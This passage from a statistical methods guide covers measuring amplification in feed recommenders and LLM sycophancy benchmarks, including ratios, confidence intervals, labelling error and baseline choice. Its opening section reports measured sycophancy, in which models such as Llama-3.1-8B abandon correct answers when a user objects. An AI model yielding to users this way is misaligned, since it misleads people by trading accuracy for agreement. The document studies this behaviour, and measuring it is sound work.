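| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free-form | +26.8 | −14.4 |
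| Qwen3-4B, free-form | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

Naming alone raised the follow rate by at least 14.1 points and by as much as 49.5 points for the mildest objections in Llama's free-form test. With naming held fixed, the timing effect reversed in three of the five tests, though two of those three used the same model.

SycEval's published gap may still be right. It combines four strengths of objection, and at the two strongest, both versions name an answer. Llama's free-form results fit this pattern, since the effect of naming an answer fell from nearly 50 points to about 5 at those strengths and was no longer significant. SycEval also tested commercial models, while the auditors could afford only small open ones. Their result shows that the original comparison can't isolate the effect of timing, but not what the correct figure would have been.

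The new condition does not isolate timing completely either. In the free-form test, the late objection introduces the suggested answer with "I think the answer is", which presents it as the user's opinion. The early objection uses "I have seen it claimed that", which is closer to reporting a third party's opinion. BASIL found that models shift further toward a user's opinion than a third party's, so part of the apparent advantage of late objections may come from this difference in wording. Using "I think" in both would remove the difference.

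Part of the naming effect also comes from how the follow rate is defined. A model that gives way to a bare objection has to guess which answer the user prefers, and it will often miss the one the researchers had in mind. Gupta and colleagues recommend reporting regressive and progressive changes separately, and their figures support this. On the multiple-choice questions, Llama gave up 59.2% of its right answers when the late objection named an answer and 29.3% when it didn't. Qwen3-4B gave up 1.0% when an answer was named and 2.0% when it wasn't. Its entire naming effect came from questions it had first got wrong, where the user suggested the right answer. Naming that answer raised the share it corrected from 13.8% to 42.4%. A single follow rate would count these corrections as sycophancy.

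The audit found a second problem in the instructions that benchmarks often include to make the model reply in a fixed format, so that software can mark the answer. When the auditors moved such an instruction from the objection to the original question and slightly reworded it, Qwen2.5-3B gave way 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B gave way 7.8 points less often on the same 36 questions, which widened the gap between the two models by 26.8 points. In the free-form test, where they moved the instruction without rewording it, Llama gave way 5.1 points less often and Qwen3-4B hardly changed. A researcher comparing models should therefore keep the format instruction in the same place in the control and test prompts, then repeat the comparison with it in the other place.

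## Calculating, reporting and checking the result

The amplification ratio and the percentage-point difference summarise the same comparison, but they can rank findings in opposite orders.

### Ratio or difference

In this invented example, a recommender shows more of two kinds of content than the baseline does:

| Content | Baseline | System | Ratio | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
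| Self-harm videos | 0.1% | 0.3% | +200% | +0.2 |
| Hostile political posts | 20% | 26% | +30% | +6 |

The ratio suits a claim about how strongly the system favours a kind of content. The recommender makes self-harm videos three times as common, so it favours them strongly even though they remain rare. The difference suits a claim about harm or dose, because it measures how much more of the content people see. Someone who views 300 items a day would see about four extra self-harm videos and 126 extra hostile posts a week. Neither measure shows whether four such videos do more damage than 126 hostile posts.

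A claim about dose also needs the number of items people view. Suppose the recommender keeps someone scrolling for 300 items a day instead of 200, and the hostile share of their feed rises from 20% to 26%. They then see 78 hostile posts a day instead of 40, which is almost double, although the share rose by only 30% in relative terms.

The AI-agent audit of X has a real example of this reversal. Toxic posts had a higher ratio than political posts (39.2% against 14.2%), but based on the baseline shares, their share rose by only about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 5.4 for political posts.

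Gallis and Turner (2019), in *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes*, recommend that medical researchers report both relative and absolute measures. A treatment that raises the probability of an outcome from 0.01% to 0.02% doubles it, but may not be worth paying for. According to *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation*, clinicians are more inclined to prescribe a drug described as halving the risk of death than one described as cutting it from 2% to 1%, even though the effect is the same.

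Writers should say "percentage points" when they mean the difference between two percentages. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives the rise in violent and graphic content between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026 as "0.05%" on both Facebook and Instagram, meaning 0.05 percentage points. The relative rise was about 32% on Facebook and 53% on Instagram, where such content had been rarer. The "49% more often" in the *Science* study of sycophancy could also mean either percentage points or a relative rise.

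Odds ratios are also sometimes mistaken for ratios of probabilities. The odds of an outcome are the share of cases with it divided by the share without it, so when an outcome rises from 20% to 26% of cases, its share increases by 30% but its odds increase by 41%. The difference is negligible for rare content and large for common content. Gallis and Turner found this mistake in published health studies and in news reports about them.

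### Zero and near-zero baselines

A ratio is unstable when the baseline is close to zero and undefined when it is zero. In the study of film and fan-fiction warnings, researchers dealt with this by adding invented items to users' histories. Other researchers add a small number to both the numerator and the denominator, which can also change the result considerably.

Ye and colleagues added 1 to each account's average appearances per 1,000 tweets. An account that appears 0.1 times per 1,000 tweets under the baseline and 0.3 times in the feed under study has increased by 200%, but their formula gives +18%. For an account that appears 20 and 60 times, which is also a 200% increase, it gives +190%. The method therefore pulls the results for rare accounts towards zero. The results also depend on an arbitrary unit, since counting per 10,000 tweets would have raised the +18% to +100%.

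The Twitter experiment's formula has a different quirk. The ranked group was four times as large as the control group, and Huszár and colleagues give the daily ratio as:

*Amplification ratio* = (ranked viewers + 1) ÷ (4 × control viewers + 4) − 1

If four people in the ranked group and one in the control group saw a politician's tweets, reach was proportionally equal, but the formula gives −37.5%. Adding 4 to both the numerator and the denominator would have given zero. The error is negligible for audiences of thousands, so it doesn't undermine the results for large parties, but it could make obscure politicians look less amplified than they were.

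When the baseline is tiny, it is usually better to report the counts and the difference. Suppose researchers find six self-harm videos among 1,000 in the recommended feed and none among 1,000 in the baseline. The baseline's true rate may still be above zero. Bootstrapping, a common method that draws thousands of random samples from the study's own data to see how much the result varies, can't show this uncertainty, because every sample drawn from the baseline data will also contain no self-harm videos. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (2026), a study of software that reads contracts, warns about this problem and suggests the Wilson interval, a standard formula that still works when the count is zero. For none in 1,000, the interval runs from zero to about 0.38%.

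### A worked confidence interval

The baseline is an estimate too, so its uncertainty belongs in the result. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics*, give a formula that Microsoft uses for percentage changes in its online experiments. When different accounts supply the two halves, it simplifies to:

*Standard error of the ratio* = (1 ÷ *B*) × √(*SE*ₛ² + (*S* ÷ *B*)² × *SE*ᵦ²)

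Here *S* and *B* are the average shares under the system and the baseline, and *SE*ₛ and *SE*ᵦ are their standard errors, which measure how far each average might be off by chance.

Suppose 100 test accounts record a ranked feed and 100 others record a chronological one. Hostile posts average 12% of the ranked feeds and 8% of the chronological feeds. The shares vary between accounts with standard deviations of 8 and 6 points. Dividing these by the square root of 100 gives standard errors of 0.8 and 0.6 points:

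*Standard error* = (1 ÷ 8) × √(0.8² + 1.5² × 0.6²) ≈ 0.15, or 15%

*95% confidence interval* = 50% ± 1.96 × 15%, or about +20% to +80%

A researcher who treated the 8% as exact would get an interval of +30% to +70%, which is too narrow. The interval for the difference is 4 ± 2 percentage points.

Recording both feeds from the same 100 accounts would give a more precise result, because accounts with a lot of hostility in one feed tend to have a lot in the other. With a correlation of 0.5 between feeds, the full formula gives an interval of about +29% to +71%. In simulations by Deng and colleagues, this kind of interval worked well with 200 or more observations per group and was slightly too narrow with 20. If the baseline might be zero, no formula can make the ratio reliable.

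### Accounts and prompts that share a design

The calculation assumes that the accounts are independent, but accounts that share a persona, like those in the AI-agent audit, are not. Suppose each group of 100 consists of ten personas with ten accounts each. For groups of equal size, the variance grows by a factor of:

1 + (accounts per persona − 1) × correlation within a persona

With a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7 and the standard error almost doubles. The interval becomes −7% to +107%, so the same data no longer show that the system amplifies anything. With only ten personas, the true interval is probably even wider.

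Prompts that share a question or passage are also not independent. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recalculated the standard error for a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages made it three times as large. On another test the increase was only 10%, so researchers have to calculate the correction for their own data. A sycophancy study with 50 questions in 20 wordings each has closer to 50 independent observations than 1,000. When bootstrapping, researchers should resample whole questions or personas. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) does this, and it marks the ordinary interval as too narrow wherever it reports one.

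Comparing a system with itself is an easy way to test the whole procedure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this check, along with cases where the researchers know a real difference exists. In a feed study, two groups of accounts could both record the chronological feed. If the measured amplification between them is 40%, a result of 50% for the ranked feed is weak evidence that ranking amplifies anything.

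### Errors in labelling

Software that labels content makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases it catches, and its specificity is the share of harmless items it correctly passes. When true cases are rare, even a small rate of false alarms can swamp them. Suppose a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity labels the self-harm videos from the earlier example:

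| | True share | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.10% | 1.09% |
| System | 0.30% | 1.27% |
| Ratio | +200% | +16% |
| Difference, in points | +0.20 | +0.18 |

False alarms have hidden nearly all of the ratio but little of the difference. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction:

*True share* = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

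Analysts estimate the two error rates from a sample that people have labelled, and widen the confidence interval to allow for errors in those estimates. The correction is unreliable for very rare content. If the true specificity were 99.1%, each corrected share would be off by about 0.11 points, which is more than the baseline itself. For such content, having people check every flagged item is often a better use of their time.

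Worse, the errors can differ between the system and the baseline. A recommended feed might contain more recovery stories, which software could mistake for content that encourages self-harm. If content that encourages self-harm actually makes up 0.1% of both, but the software's specificity is 99% for the baseline and 98% for the recommended feed, the feed would appear to amplify that content by 92%.

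Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an error of this kind when language models marked other models' answers. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one marker's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points. A method that used a separate human-labelled sample for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but made its lead about three times too large. Researchers studying amplification should therefore have people label a sample from each side of the comparison, and treat the result cautiously if the error rates differ.

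The choice of labelling model adds uncertainty that a larger sample can't remove. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed a safety test in which differences between three judge models accounted for 44% of the variance in the final score, while prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. Across that test and a test of political labelling, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. Adding a second and third labelling model would have helped more than adding test items.

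### What a study should report

In *Making Amplification Measurable*, Stray and colleagues list five things that a measure of amplification should specify. These are the first five rows below, and the last three rows come from the problems described above.

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The content, and how the study identified it | Readers can judge whether the label fits the claim, and whether labelling errors could explain the result |
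| The baseline, including its settings | A vague name such as "non-personalised" can cover feeds that give opposite results |
| The outcome, preferably impressions | Likes and shares say more about users than about the recommender |
| How the study separated the recommender from its users | Platforms and regulators can change the recommender much more easily than they can change people |
| The dates and length of the comparison | Users, publishers and rival platforms adapt, so a short-run effect may fade or grow |
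| Exposure on both sides, with raw counts | Anyone can then calculate the ratio and the difference, and spot a tiny baseline |
| Intervals, and the number of independent personas, users or questions | A thousand near-copies can make a weak result look precise |
| The result under at least one other baseline | It shows how far the conclusion depends on the researcher's choice |

A result for the worked example could then read: "In March 2026, hostile political posts made up 12% of ranked feeds and 8% of chronological feeds, a relative difference of +50% (95% confidence interval +20% to +80%) and an absolute difference of 4 percentage points (2 to 6)."

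The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, found that the first audits under the Digital Services Act reported too little about their data, metrics and methods for anyone to compare them. Reporting guidelines alone may not fix this. Medical guidelines tell researchers to report both relative and absolute effects, but *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites reviews in which only 8% to 20% of trials did so.

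### A main baseline and a rival

Researchers should publicly record their main baseline before they see the results. The invented feed in the first section gave ratios of +300%, +50%, −20% and −40% depending on the baseline, so a researcher who chose afterwards could report either an increase or a decrease. Labelling offers similar freedom. Messing cites a study by Baumann and colleagues in which deliberately choosing the labelling model and prompt could reverse the direction of 68% of statistically significant effects.

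ISD's *Bridging policy and research under the DSA* (2026) defines unequal amplification of political content relative to a "neutral or alternative baseline", so each study that uses the definition still has to choose a baseline.

The rival baseline should address an objection that a reasonable critic would raise. If the main baseline is a chronological feed, the critic may say that users want the extra posts, so users' own history is a good rival. Stray and colleagues suggest comparing more than two algorithms. Similarly, when colleagues at Twitter worried about relying on a single set of media bias ratings, the company's researchers licensed a second set and published the results from both, even though they differed.

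When two baselines disagree, researchers should report both results and explain what each one measures. In the invented feed, the ranked version contains 50% more hostile posts than a time-ordered feed would, but 20% fewer than this user has chosen in the past. The first result matters to someone deciding whether to switch ranking off, and the second to someone who claims that the app pushes people beyond their tastes. Researchers should still lead with the result from the baseline they fixed in advance.

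### Checking a headline

A reviewer who sees the hypothetical headline "The app doubles exposure to self-harm content" should first find out what baseline it uses. If the baseline is last year's exposure, the headline describes a trend, which events in the news could explain. If the baseline is exposure on another app, the two apps may have different users, which could explain the difference.

A survey reported by the Molly Rose Foundation (2026), a British suicide-prevention charity, shows the second problem. The charity said that a teenager's chance of seeing high-risk material was over three times as high on TikTok as on Instagram. It based this on the teenagers who had seen such material anywhere, of whom 76% had seen it on TikTok and 23% on Instagram. TikTok's lead could partly reflect how many teenagers use it, and for how long. Revealing Reality (2025), a research company, had compared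 children who spent 30 to 120 minutes a day on each platform, and found that 31% of TikTok users and 13% of Instagram users had seen high-risk content in the past week. TikTok's rate is still more than double Instagram's, but comparing the two platforms doesn't measure how much either one's ranking adds.

Suppose the report under the invented headline has a suitable baseline and correct arithmetic. Sixty test accounts each watched 500 videos with personalisation on, and another 60 each watched 500 with it off. Software flagged 120 of the 30,000 personalised videos (0.4%) and 60 of the 30,000 others (0.2%).

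The reviewer should check what "exposure" and "self-harm content" mean. *Algorithmically driven exposure to online self-harm content*, by Bear, Soneson and colleagues, reports a survey of English students aged 11 to 18 in which 34.5% had seen self-harm content in the past month, more than half of them only once or twice. An app could double the number of such videos seen by students who already see many without exposing any more students. The researchers also note that self-harm content ranges from support for recovery to graphic images, so a doubling of supportive content would mean something different from a doubling of graphic images.

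Their survey could not support the headline by itself. Two-thirds of the exposed students had seen the content through feed suggestions, but that figure only measures how the content reached them. When most viewing comes from a feed, the feed will be the most common route even if it shows less of the content than another design would.

The reviewer then asks whose feeds the accounts represent. *TikTok and Instagram accused of pushing suicide-related content to teens* (Galvin, 2025) describes test accounts that posed as a 15-year-old girl who had already engaged with such material. That is a sensible way to study a vulnerable user, but it reveals little about the average teenager. If the invented study trained its accounts this way, the headline should include that fact.

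The remaining checks concern the numbers. Each row below starts again from the original figures:

| What the reviewer learns | Result | Verdict on "doubles" |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers watch about 250 videos a day | One extra flagged video every two days | Stands, but the headline should give the amount |
| The flagged videos are concentrated on a few accounts, which doubles the standard error | Interval of −24% to +224%, instead of +38% to +162% | Unproven |
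| People confirm 50 of the 120 flagged videos and 40 of the 60 | +25% | Wrong, unless the software missed many more in the personalised feed |
| A random sample of the app's videos contains 0.4% | 0% relative to random videos | Stands for the original baseline only |

The last row needs the most care. With personalisation off, the app in this example shows popular videos, which contain half as much self-harm content as its videos in general. A parent choosing the setting needs to know that turning personalisation on removes that protection. But the personalised feed contains no more self-harm content than a random selection would, so the study does not support the stronger claim that the app's recommender favours self-harm videos.
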